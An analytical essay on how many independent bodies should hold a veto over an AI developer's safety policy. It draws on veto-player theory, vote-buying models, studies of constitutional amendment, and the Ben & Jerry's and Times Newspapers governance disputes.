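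The status quo can also shift without a vote. Tsebelis gives the example of a social security law, which can have very different effects years later, when another generation retires. Similarly, a fixed list of safeguards may protect people less as models become more capable. A framework that was at 7 when the bodies adopted it might be at only 5 two years later. The board would then block every attempt to restore the original level of protection, although nobody had agreed to lower it. Tsebelis also notes that the old policy does not always stay in force when the bodies fail to agree, and a different default changes what each of them will accept.

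Measuring preferences by distance is another simplification, since it implies that the outside party at 8 would dislike a framework at 10 as much as one at 6. In practice, that party might worry far more about safeguards that are too weak. Tsebelis acknowledges that real legislators may care which side of their ideal point a policy falls on, but argues that accounting for this would complicate the presentation without changing the logic.

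Bargains across issues are harder to model. A single scale leaves them out, and a two-issue map includes only trades between those two issues. A board might win the outside party's consent by offering something that appears nowhere in the framework, such as money for safety research or a say in appointing executives. The theory would then wrongly predict that the existing policy would not change. It can also predict a change that doesn't happen, because the core assumes that the parties can enforce their agreements. If the board promises more disclosure next year in return for looser safeguards now, the outside party may refuse a deal it would otherwise like, because it does not trust the board to keep its promise.

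The theory is also better at ruling out changes than at predicting which ones will happen. Tsebelis treats a large winset as necessary but not sufficient for significant change. A board that can loosen its safety framework without anyone else's consent may still leave it untouched for years. When Tsebelis tested the theory on national constitutions, he therefore expected countries with strict amendment rules to have consistently few major amendments, and countries with lenient rules to vary, with some having many and others hardly any.

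## What each added veto blocks and what it protects against

An extra veto can block improvements to a safety policy as well as changes that harmfully loosen it, so a developer needs a way to decide how many vetoes to add. A simple calculation shows how both effects grow with each new body.

### A calculation with illustrative numbers

Suppose each body approves a justified change with probability *g* and an unjustified loosening with probability *c*. Suppose the bodies also judge independently, although bodies that share members or information often will not. If *n* bodies must all consent, a justified change passes with probability *g*ⁿ and an unjustified loosening with probability *c*ⁿ. The table uses illustrative values of *g* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5 because nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI developer.

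| Bodies that must consent | Justified changes that pass | Unjustified loosenings that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 6.25% |

Each new body can stop only what the others would have let through, so its benefit shrinks quickly. Out of 100 unjustified loosenings and 100 justified changes, a second body stops 25 of the loosenings and 9 of the justified changes on average. A third stops another 12.5 loosenings and 8.1 justified changes, and a fourth another 6.25 and 7.3. If the two errors are equally harmful, the fourth veto does more harm than good, and the developer should stop at three.

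In general, going from *n* bodies to *n* + 1 is worthwhile only if

*w* × *c*ⁿ × (1 − *c*) > *g*ⁿ × (1 − *g*)

where *w* is the harm of adopting an unjustified loosening divided by the harm of blocking a justified change. With the numbers above, a second body is worth adding if *w* is more than 0.36, a third if it is more than 0.65, a fourth if it is more than 1.17 and a fifth if it is more than 2.1. The required weight grows by a factor of *g*/*c*, here 1.8, with each body.

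| Weight on a wrong loosening (*w*) | Best number of bodies | Justified changes that pass | Unjustified loosenings that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 65.6% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 6 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 7 | 47.8% | 0.8% |

Someone who thinks wrongly loosening a safety policy is ten times as harmful as blocking a justified change should accept a rule that blocks more than half of all justified changes. This is reasonable only if most of the blocked changes are minor. Some could be urgently needed tightenings, and blocking one of those might be as dangerous as adopting a bad loosening.

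The mix of proposals also matters. If justified changes are four times as common as unjustified loosenings, the developer should divide *w* by four. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the weight becomes 0.25, and adding even a second body does more harm than it prevents.

Improving each body's judgement helps more than adding bodies. If each body approved 20% of unjustified loosenings, and blocking a justified change counted as much as approving an unjustified loosening, the best number of bodies would be two. Together they would approve 81% of justified changes and 4% of unjustified loosenings. If each body instead approved 80% of unjustified loosenings, the best number would be six, and together they would approve only 53% of justified changes and 26% of unjustified loosenings.

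The calculation also assumes that each proposal is submitted only once. If the three bodies judged each submission independently, an unjustified loosening with a 12.5% chance of passing would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in five submissions. A developer could therefore strengthen its existing vetoes by limiting how soon anyone may resubmit a rejected proposal.

### The cost of reaching agreement

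The economists Buchanan and Tullock described a similar trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the group would decide. *External costs* are the harm that person expects from others' decisions, and they fall to zero when everyone must agree. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply as a rule approaches unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they wrote that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

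Their decision costs include the value of agreements never reached, which corresponds to the blocked justified changes in the calculation above. They also include bargaining, which the calculation leaves out. When a group needs only some of its members' votes, a member who demands too much gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. Requiring everyone's consent removes that option, so each member can profit from being stubborn.

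A developer with even two veto players is in the second situation. An outside party might, for example, refuse a harmless correction until the developer agrees to fund its research. Buchanan and Tullock thought that small groups could often reach unanimity with moderate effort, so bargaining among three bodies may be manageable. Even so, a developer has some reason to choose veto players who want little from it besides a good safety policy.

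Buchanan and Tullock also argued that a group should not make all its decisions by the same rule. People want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away rights they already have. In their example, a zoning board may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before it lets one owner use land in a new way. Loosening a safety framework is similar, because the developer benefits while other people lose some protection. Tightening one mostly burdens the developer itself, so the same argument gives less reason to require several bodies to consent.

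### Why the bodies should answer to different people

In *The Bicameral Legislature*, also part of the 1962 book, Buchanan and Tullock calculated how much protection a second chamber adds. If a single chamber votes by simple majority, a bill needs the support of just over half the voters in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters. A minority of that size can pass a bill by trading votes if it cares more about the bill than everyone else does. A second chamber with the same districts adds no protection, because the same quarter of voters controls both.

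The result changes if each district in the second chamber draws equally on every district in the first. The minority then needs a quarter of the voters to win each chamber. If these two groups overlap only by chance, they share a sixteenth of all voters, so the minority needs 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16 of all voters to win both chambers. Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012) restated the argument in this form in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*.

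A single chamber could provide the same protection by requiring a seven-eighths majority, but that would make it much harder to pass proposals that most voters support and nobody feels especially strongly about. A second chamber barely affects such proposals, because a majority of the whole population usually has a majority in both chambers. At an AI developer, a second body that answers to different people might similarly block a bargain that serves one interest while allowing changes with broad support.

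Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that no real legislature has districts that cut across each other so completely. The assumption that overlap is left to chance is also weaker at a company. They argued that nobody would deliberately recruit voters who counted in both chambers, because those voters would demand about twice as much as the rest. But an investor trying to influence a dozen directors and trustees could easily work out which of them had influence over two bodies, and might think them worth the extra effort.

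Grofman and colleagues point out that the *Federalist Papers*, which defended the proposed United States Constitution in the 1780s, favored chambers that differed in more than their voters. The papers argued that longer terms would protect senators from immediate electoral pressure and give them time to deliberate. A developer could likewise give its trustees longer terms than its directors.

A second decision can come from the same body as the first. In *Bicameralism*, the legal scholar Levmore (1992) examined when two decisions are better than one. Vermeule (2011) classed two-chamber legislatures among "second-opinion mechanisms", and proposed that the United States Supreme Court should have to decide a point twice before it became binding law. A developer's board could similarly have to approve a loosening twice, several months apart. This would allow time for new evidence to emerge without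 creating another body that could hold out for concessions. It would offer little protection if the same directors were under the same pressure both times.

### Capture as a purchase

The calculation so far assumes the bodies are honest but fallible. Someone who wants the policy loosened might instead try to win them over, perhaps with jobs, investment or access to the company. Suppose three bodies all oppose the change, and winning over the safety committee costs 3, the board 5 and an outside body 20, in arbitrary units. All three must consent, so getting the policy loosened costs 28.

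Now suppose that all three support a tightening, and that turning each of them against it costs the same as before. The buyer needs only one refusal, so it pays 3 to win over the committee. If the board had decided alone, loosening the framework or blocking a tightening would each have cost 5. The two extra vetoes make loosening more than five times as expensive, but they also lower the cost of blocking a tightening from 5 to 3.

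Passing a change costs the sum of the bodies' prices, while blocking one costs only the lowest of them. In this example, the committee is a poor addition because it raises the price of loosening the framework by only 3 and becomes the cheapest place to block a tightening. The outside party raises the price of loosening by 20 without making a tightening any cheaper to block. A body that already agrees with the buyer costs nothing, so if the board wanted to loosen the framework, the price would be 23 instead of 28.

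A developer can avoid some of this problem by requiring the extra consents only for loosening. Preventing a tightening would then cost 5 again. However, a competitor that wanted to keep the developer restricted could still block a justified loosening for 3. Someone would also have to classify each change, which is difficult when a new version strengthens some safeguards and weakens others.

#### When someone pays to defend the policy

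The result changes if someone else is bidding to keep the existing policy. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two buyers who make offers in turn, with the losing side always getting a last chance to respond, and shows that buying extra votes can be cheaper than buying a bare majority.

Buying a larger coalition can be cheaper, as a committee of three that decides by majority shows. Suppose a defender of the policy will spend up to 10. If the challenger pays only two members, the defender can defeat the change by winning back either of them, so the challenger must pay each one 10, or 20 in total. If the challenger pays all three, the defender has to win back two, so 5 each is enough and the total falls to 15. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for when bare majorities form.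 Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired the condition with an extra assumption. The error did not affect the point about larger coalitions.

*Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (Myerson and Diermeier, 1999) extended this kind of analysis to legislatures with several chambers. The *hurdle factor* is the multiple of the defender's budget that a challenger needs to pass a change. *Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) shows how to calculate it for any voting rule and gives a value of 3/2 for the three-member committee.

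If members have no preference of their own and any *b* of the *n* members can block a change, the hurdle factor is *n*/*b*. A seven-member board has a factor of 1.75 if a change needs four votes and 3.5 if it needs six. Three bodies that each hold a veto have a factor of 3. Because all three must consent, there are no spare votes the challenger could buy to save money.

This protection depends on someone being willing to defend the policy, because tripling a defender's budget of zero still gives zero. The people whom a weaker framework would endanger may have no organised way to reach the trustees, in which case only the bodies' own convictions would protect the policy. The protection also depends on the order of the offers. If management can make its offer last, perhaps because it meets each body just before the vote, it only needs to outspend the defender. Separate vetoes still help in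 this case, because management could win against a three-member committee that decides by majority with slightly more than two-thirds of the defender's budget.

Bribing enough members to capture a single body can cost surprisingly little. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. Jurors who believe the outcome is certain have less reason to refuse a bribe. In the paper's simple example, the briber's best strategy is likewise to make small, visible offers to more members than necessary. This trick is harder to use against separate bodies that know they can each stop the change alone, but it could still work within one of them.

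Enlarging a committee is an unreliable defence against capture. In a model by Louis-Sidois and a co-author, doubling both the number of members and the number of votes required less than doubles the cost of capture. They also found that having members vote in sequence makes small committees more expensive to capture and large ones cheaper, so a small safety committee might benefit from voting in turn.

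An outside veto can also change how the existing bodies organise themselves. Myerson and Diermeier showed that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a legislative chamber to create internal veto players or supermajority rules, whereas members of a single chamber have more reason to delegate power to a leader. In their model, the chamber adds these hurdles to increase what lobbyists offer its members. Directors may not have that motive, but once a trust has a veto, they might still add similar hurdles to gain bargaining power. This could make the framework harder to change than its designers intended.

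### Evidence from corruption in legislatures

Research on corruption gives only qualified support for adding a second chamber. In *Bicameralism and corruption*, Testa (2010) combined a model of legislators, voters and a lobby with data from 35 democracies between 1996 and 2004. A second chamber made legislators more accountable when one party controlled both chambers and the parties were far apart politically, but less accountable when different parties controlled the chambers.

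Testa's result seems to conflict with the advice to choose the members of each body differently. The conflict is only partial, because the same party can control two chambers that represent different voters. One possible explanation for the result is that voters cannot easily tell whom to blame when rival parties share control. The study compares countries rather than companies, so it is weak evidence about how a board and a trust would behave, but it suggests that disagreement between bodies is not enough to prevent capture.

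In the model from *Government corruption and legislative procedures*, a second chamber that can amend bills works better than one that can only accept or reject them. This is another reason to let a safety committee propose its own wording for policy changes.

Deadlines can make a second chamber harmful. *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms* (Facchini and Testa, 2016) studies proposals in fourteen American states to abolish one legislative chamber. In its model, when lawmakers face a strict deadline, a second chamber can weaken their bargaining position against a lobby and make them less accountable to voters. An AI developer could create similar pressure by asking several bodies to approve a looser safety policy just before a planned release. Requiring the developer to submit proposals well in advance would reduce this risk.

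### Whether more vetoes weaken responsibility

Adding bodies may also make each of them less careful. A committee that expects the board to catch any mistake has less reason to study a proposal closely, and after an accident each body can point out that the others also approved the change. Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?* describes an early version of this debate. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought a second legislative chamber representing the same people was useless at best. James Wilson, one of the American founders, replied that two chambers could gather more information than one. But Wilson overlooked the possibility that each chamber would rely on the other to do that work.

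This loss of care could cancel the whole benefit of the extra vetoes. In the earlier example, one careful body approves 50% of unjustified loosenings. If adding two more bodies made all three relax, so that each approved 80%, 51% would pass all three. A relaxed body would probably also approve more justified changes. If each approved 97% of these instead of 90%, 91% would pass all three. The developer would therefore get almost the same results from three relaxed bodies as from one careful one, with three times as many reviews.

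*Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023) found that second chambers in American states were less likely to agree to the first chamber's bills in professionalised legislatures, whose members have more time and resources. Brown and Garlick argue that lawmakers need that time and those resources to evaluate the other chamber's bills properly. A higher rejection rate does not prove better judgement, since a well-staffed chamber may also block good bills. Even so, a developer that gives a trust or committee a veto should probably also pay for staff who can assess proposals independently, and require each body to publish its own reasons for approving a looser safety policy.

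## What constitutions show about added vetoes

If each added veto blocks some changes, countries with stricter amendment rules should amend their constitutions less often. Political scientists have tested this since the 1990s, with conflicting results. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake et al., 2023) lists six studies that found fewer amendments under strict rules and four that found no effect.

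### Whether strict rules reduce amendment

In one of the earliest comparisons, in 1994, Donald Lutz scored the amendment rules of 50 American states and 32 countries, mainly by the majorities they require. He found that constitutions with harder rules were amended less often. But most of his cases were American states, which share a national constitution and a party system, and Tsebelis reports that a later researcher could not successfully apply Lutz's index to new countries.

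In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argued that a country's formal rules predict constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable. They had no direct measure of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution. Their data covered 790 current and past constitutions from dictatorships and democracies.

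The previous amendment rate predicted the current one well, while no feature of the amendment rule had a statistically significant effect. Contrary to expectation, higher voting thresholds were associated with more amendments. Among the procedural features, only the number of actors who must approve a change was related to amendment rates in the expected direction, and an extra veto increases that number.

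In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, Tsebelis (2025) objected to the view that culture explains how often countries amend their constitutions. He saw no reason why decisions about today's constitution should depend on how often people amended the last one. He also found that most of the countries he checked had kept equally strict amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so a steady amendment rate might reflect the same rules rather than the same culture.

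His third objection was that including the past amendment rate as an explanatory variable can hide the effect of anything else that persists over time, such as the rules. Tsebelis simulated data in which three features of the rules had known effects, and analysed them as Ginsburg and Melton had. With 100 cases, the method estimated an effect of 0.1 for a feature whose true effect was 0.8. The estimates for the other two had the wrong sign, and only the past amendment rate was statistically significant. The simulation shows that the method can miss a real effect, but not that it missed one in Ginsburg and Melton's data.

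Culture may still affect how often constitutions are amended. In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, Tarabar and Young (2019) studied up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries using survey-based measures of national attitudes. Individualism and discomfort with uncertainty both helped explain amendment rates, and once the analysis included them, the previous constitution's rate no longer did. Tsebelis is sceptical because the same measures fail to predict policies that these attitudes should affect more directly. For example, individualistic countries collect more income tax, not less.

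For his own test, Tsebelis built an index that adds up the majorities each elected body must reach. A simple majority in parliament counts as 0.5, and so does a referendum. Greece scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, because two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, one of them by three-fifths. A second chamber adds to the score only to the extent that its party composition differs from the first chamber's, so two chambers with identical compositions would count as one. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers, but it scores about 0.85 rather than 1.33 because their compositions are fairly similar.

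Across 94 democracies, countries that scored one standard deviation higher on this index had amendments in a smaller share of years, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. A relationship this strong would rarely appear by chance (*p* = 0.0003), but the index alone accounts for only about 11% of the differences between countries. Tsebelis's 2025 book extended the test to 103 countries by including slightly less democratic ones, and the results were again statistically significant.

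Tsebelis left out dictatorships because a written rule cannot explain the behaviour of a government that ignores it. *Changing the rules* (Jensen, Kuenzi and Mehanna, 2022) examines a harder case, 41 African countries that held multi-party elections between 1990 and 2020, many of them with weak democratic institutions. The more institutions had to approve a constitutional amendment, the less likely a country was to pass one between one election and the next. This held both in the full sample and in the 28 countries with more competitive elections.

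Amendment was also more likely when the largest party held a larger share of the seats needed to pass one. Jensen and colleagues measured this by dividing the party's share of seats by the share required, so a party with 55% of the seats under a 60% rule scored 0.92. Malawi requires only a two-thirds vote in a single chamber to amend its constitution, and it did so three times in the first three years. But President Muluzi failed to extend his term limit because his party lacked the seats. In Zambia, President Chiluba's party had enough seats to let him run for a third term, but 59 of its legislators pledged in writing to block the amendment.

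Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, found a similar pattern by counting the veto players that the party system and the decision rule together produce. Even among countries with similar rules, those with more veto players were less likely to amend their constitutions. This suggests that the same amendment clause could protect an AI developer's safety policy strongly under one board and barely at all under another.

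### Which changes to count

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count amendments. Most have counted all of them equally. By that method, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy would count the same as a corrected footnote. Tsebelis argues that veto players should matter most for important changes, because people think harder about these and are less likely to attempt one they expect to fail. He cites research on the United States Congress in which divided party control reduced landmark laws by about 30% but increased trivial ones.

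He therefore asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into three classes. The highest class included amendments that transformed relations between branches of government or created a new category of rights. Most amendments fell into the lowest class.

Tsebelis expected amendment rates to vary more among countries with lenient amendment rules than among those with strict ones, because lenient rules permit amendments without causing them. An ordinary regression estimates only the average rate, so he switched to a model that also estimates the spread.

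Both the average and the spread of amendment frequency fell as rules became stricter. The evidence that the rules had an effect was stronger for important amendments (*p* below 0.001) than for all amendments together (*p* = 0.008). For important amendments, most of the model's explanatory power came from the spread. Strict rules seem to rule out frequent major change, but lenient rules are a poor guide to how often a country will make such changes.

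These results have some weaknesses. A smaller *p*-value does not mean a larger effect. An expert may also rate an amendment as more important because it was hard to pass, which would create some of the expected relationship in the data. Tsebelis had only one expert for some countries.

Researchers also have to decide how to score a constitution that can be amended in several ways. Tsebelis scored the procedure that appears first in the text and subtracted 0.01 if there was an alternative. Jensen and colleagues scored the easiest procedure, which fits veto-player theory better. A company's safety policy that normally needed three consents but let the board act alone in an emergency would look strict under Tsebelis's method and lenient under Jensen's.

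### Why countries abolish some vetoes

Studies of amendment rates take existing vetoes as given, but people frustrated by a veto have a motive to abolish it. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) asked which vetoes survive. Across 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015, they identified eight institutions with an absolute or nearly absolute veto over ordinary laws. Seven were second chambers, and the eighth was a Finnish rule that let one-third of parliament suspend a bill until after the next election.

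They argued that institutions with equal formal power can constrain a government to different degrees. They considered a chamber's veto more restrictive if, for example, the government could not dissolve the chamber or the chamber could dismiss the cabinet. They scored eight institutions from 0 to 6 based on six features, but every institution scored either 2 or 4.

They also measured how often a possible governing coalition would have a majority in both the lower house (in Finland, the whole parliament) and the veto institution, or in neither. A score of 1 would mean that the two always matched.

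| Country | Restrictiveness | Match with lower house | What happened to the veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | 4 | 0.75 | Abolished in 1987 |
| Sweden | 4 | 0.91 | Abolished in 1970 |
| Belgium | 4 | 0.97 | Abolished in 1995 |
| Japan | 4 | 0.90 | Survived |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.93 | Survived |
| Italy | 4 | 0.96 | Survived |
| Australia | 2 | 0.76 | Survived |
| Germany | 2 | 0.71 | Survived |

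Ganghof and Eppner concluded that countries tend to weaken or abolish a restrictive veto unless the institution holding it has much the same party composition as the lower house. Finland fits this well. Its constitution was fairly rigid, but by the late 1980s everyone who had to agree to the reform had come to want it.

Sweden fits less neatly, because its two chambers usually matched. Ganghof and Eppner argue that their measure understates the conflict. The Social Democrats' extra seats in the upper house helped keep their opponents out of government, so those parties campaigned for a single chamber. The Social Democrats agreed only after losing ground in elections, as part of a package that included a new electoral system.

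Belgium had the most closely matched chambers of all, yet it still removed its Senate's veto as part of becoming a federation. Italy nearly did the same. As its two chambers became less alike, Prime Minister Matteo Renzi proposed sharply reducing the Senate's powers. The change required either two-thirds majorities in both chambers or simple majorities followed by a referendum. According to Tsebelis, Renzi chose the referendum because two-thirds of the senators would never have agreed. Voters then rejected his plan.

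This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only eight cases, one of which contradicts the prediction and another of which needs a special explanation. If the pattern is real, it creates a problem for anyone designing a veto, because close agreement between two bodies protects the second one's veto partly by making it rarely matter. A trust that always agreed with an AI developer's board might keep its veto for decades without ever blocking a decision.

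Australia and Germany suggest a way to avoid this. In both countries, the upper house has kept its veto even though its majority often differs from the lower house's. Australian governments can usually find different partners in the Senate for different bills. In Germany, each state's delegation must cast all its votes together, so the national parties cannot control their members there. Both arrangements make it easier to reach agreement one issue at a time. A developer could let trustees judge each change separately and forbid them to act as a bloc for whoever appointed them.

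Strict vetoes also affect who holds power. Ganghof and Eppner found that a possible coalition was roughly 1.8 to 2.5 times as likely to form a government if it controlled an institution with a strict veto, while controlling one with a permissive veto made no clear difference. Politicians can therefore avoid conflict over a strict veto by governing with the people who hold it. An AI developer's executives might similarly respond to a trust's veto by trying to influence the choice of trustees.

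### The Articles of Confederation

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in 1781 and gave every state a veto over amendments. A change needed the agreement of Congress and then of all thirteen state legislatures. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that Americans never amended the Articles.

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress had no power to tax and depended on payments that the states often failed to make. In 1781 it asked the states for the power to collect an *impost*, a 5% duty on imports, to repay its war debts. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its approval. In 1783 Congress proposed a new version that would expire after 25 years and let the states appoint the collectors. By 1786 New York was the main obstacle, because it would accept the duty only on conditions that Congress rejected.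 Rhode Island and New York both had busy ports and valued their own income from trade, so each had a local reason to block a measure that most other states wanted.

If thirteen states each had a veto and each independently had a 90% chance of approving a justified change, the change would pass only about 25% of the time. If nine approvals were enough, it would pass more than 99% of the time.

The convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 drafted a new Constitution instead of proposing amendments under the Articles of Confederation. The Constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. The convention also bypassed the state legislatures by asking specially elected conventions to ratify. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, could no longer stop the change. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and the new government began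 work the next year without Rhode Island or North Carolina. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, shortly after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

The unanimity rule blocked every amendment but did not prevent the replacement of the whole document. An AI developer could likewise publish a new safety framework under another name and let the old one lapse. But strict amendment rules do not always lead to replacement. Tsebelis lists nine democratic constitutions that have lasted more than a century. Six have lenient amendment rules, but the other three, including the current American one, are among the more rigid.

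### What this implies for a company

Together, these studies moderately support the prediction that a company would change its safety policy less often if more bodies had to consent. We cannot infer from them how much less often, because a company has no voters or competing parties and can often replace the members of its bodies more easily than a country can. We also cannot infer whether the blocked changes were good or bad, because researchers counted amendments and sometimes rated their importance, but did not judge their merits.

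## What happened when companies gave independent bodies a veto

Owners who sell a company sometimes want to protect its mission after the sale, and a buyer may agree to give an independent body a veto to win the deal. Three of these arrangements have detailed public records. They involved the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the British newspapers *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*, and Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*. They are closer to an AI developer's situation than national constitutions are, because each body had to restrain a company that owned the business and paid its bills.

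Three cases are too few to show how often such vetoes succeed. The record also overrepresents open disputes, because the courts and the press usually don't hear about plans that an owner quietly drops to avoid a veto.

### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 through a merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen later submitted to a court in *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). The agreement set up a board of eleven: seven independent directors, two directors chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, the chief executive and one Unilever appointee. The independent directors nominated their own successors each year, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

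The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board. Unilever also chose the chief executive, after consulting a committee of directors, and made the final decision on the annual business plan.

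The board apparently used its powers for years without a public dispute. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the directors' side, credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients.

The first serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. According to the brief, Unilever at first supported the decision but later sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent. The directors sued in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to fund several causes, including $5 million for organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

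In 2024 the directors sued again. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about President Trump and the war in Gaza, and of ousting a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

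#### The 2025 and 2026 disputes with Magnum

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. New governance rules limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, so Mittal and two others had to leave. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had gone by late January 2026, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

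The merger agreement restricted the removal of directors but did not mention term limits. The directors called the changes a purge, while Unilever called them a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Magnum also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, which then joined the lawsuit. Magnum said it was committed to funding the foundation and had only brought the brand into line with the merger agreement and its standard corporate governance, according to a statement quoted in Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

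On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes the court as acknowledging that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. But the court found that the agreement listed all the board's powers, and a right to sue for the company was not among them. Since Magnum owns Ben & Jerry's, the ruling leaves no one independent to enforce most of the board's powers in court. The directors' brief had warned that this reading would make their rights depend on the owner policing itself.

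The judge did let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and continue with claims over missed payments. The merger agreement helps to explain why they could challenge the eligibility rules. It allows anyone who was a director just before an alleged breach to enforce its rules on appointments and removals, but gives directors no similar right over the social mission. The agreement therefore protected the directors' seats better than their powers.

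Days later, the company named three new independent directors and announced plans to replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The court could still side with the former directors on the eligibility rules.

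#### Whether the board overreached

The owners can reasonably argue that a guardian can exceed its mandate. Withdrawing from a territory affects sales and contracts, and the agreement left operations to Unilever. The attached articles of incorporation also describe the social mission as "progressive, nonpartisan", which arguably excludes attacks on a sitting president. The directors can answer that the agreement allowed the mission to evolve, and that its list of aims included public advocacy on campaign finance and the national budget. The text does not clearly settle either question.

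Magnum has also made personal accusations, claiming that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her side replied in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) that the toxic-workplace complaint rested on unspecified comments to unspecified people, and that the owner had counted her objection to cheaper ingredients as wasting resources. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. Even if some of the accusations are true, they would be a stronger reason to replace the chair than to end three directors' terms at once.

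### Times Newspapers

Rupert Murdoch's company bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981, when he already owned *The Sun* and the *News of the World*. The British government consented on conditions covering the papers' separate publication, the number and powers of the holding company's independent national directors, and editorial control over journalists and political opinion, according to UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022).

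Murdoch's company needed the approval of a majority of the six independent directors to appoint or dismiss an editor, and new independent directors needed the approval of those already serving. If an editor and the management disagreed about a matter the conditions covered, the independent directors made the final decision.

The first serious conflict came within about a year, when Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*, fell out with Murdoch over editorial independence. Evans resigned in March 1982 after Murdoch asked him to go. The directors could veto dismissals, but a resignation did not need their approval.

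The veto over appointments had a similar gap. In January 2013 the independent directors withheld approval of John Witherow and Martin Ivens, the company's choices to edit the two papers. The company made both men acting editors, so the veto delayed their formal appointment but didn't stop them from running the papers. The directors approved them later that year.

#### The minister's consent

The owner could not loosen these conditions without a minister's agreement. In 2019 Murdoch's British company, by then called News UK, wanted the two papers to share journalists and other resources. The culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, wanted the 1981 arrangements updated to strengthen the safeguards before he gave final approval. The culture department's *Signed Notice of Acceptance for Times Sunday Times Merger case* (DCMS, 2019) records his finding that the arrangements "lacked clarity and certainty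 over roles and responsibilities".

The new undertakings let the papers share resources as far as the editors agreed. In return, the independent directors had to report to the minister on whether the company was complying. Wright said that he and the competition regulator would also have an explicit duty to monitor how well the safeguards worked (Parallel Parliament, 2019). The company gained flexibility by accepting more oversight, which is the kind of trade veto-player theory predicts when a policy covers several issues.

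In February 2021, News UK asked the government to release it from the undertakings altogether, arguing that falling print circulation and changes in the media had made them outdated. The editors and the independent directors supported the request, according to the UK government's *Invitation to Comment*. The media regulator Ofcom advised that a release would not raise public interest concerns about accurate news, free expression of opinion or the range of views in newspapers. The UK government's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022) records that nobody objected when the minister announced that she was inclined to agree. She released the company in February 2022.

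The independent directors then left. Press Gazette reported that News UK had proposed a committee of at least three members to monitor editorial independence and mediate disputes. Mediation is weaker than the directors' former power to make final decisions, and the company no longer needs a minister's permission to change the arrangement.

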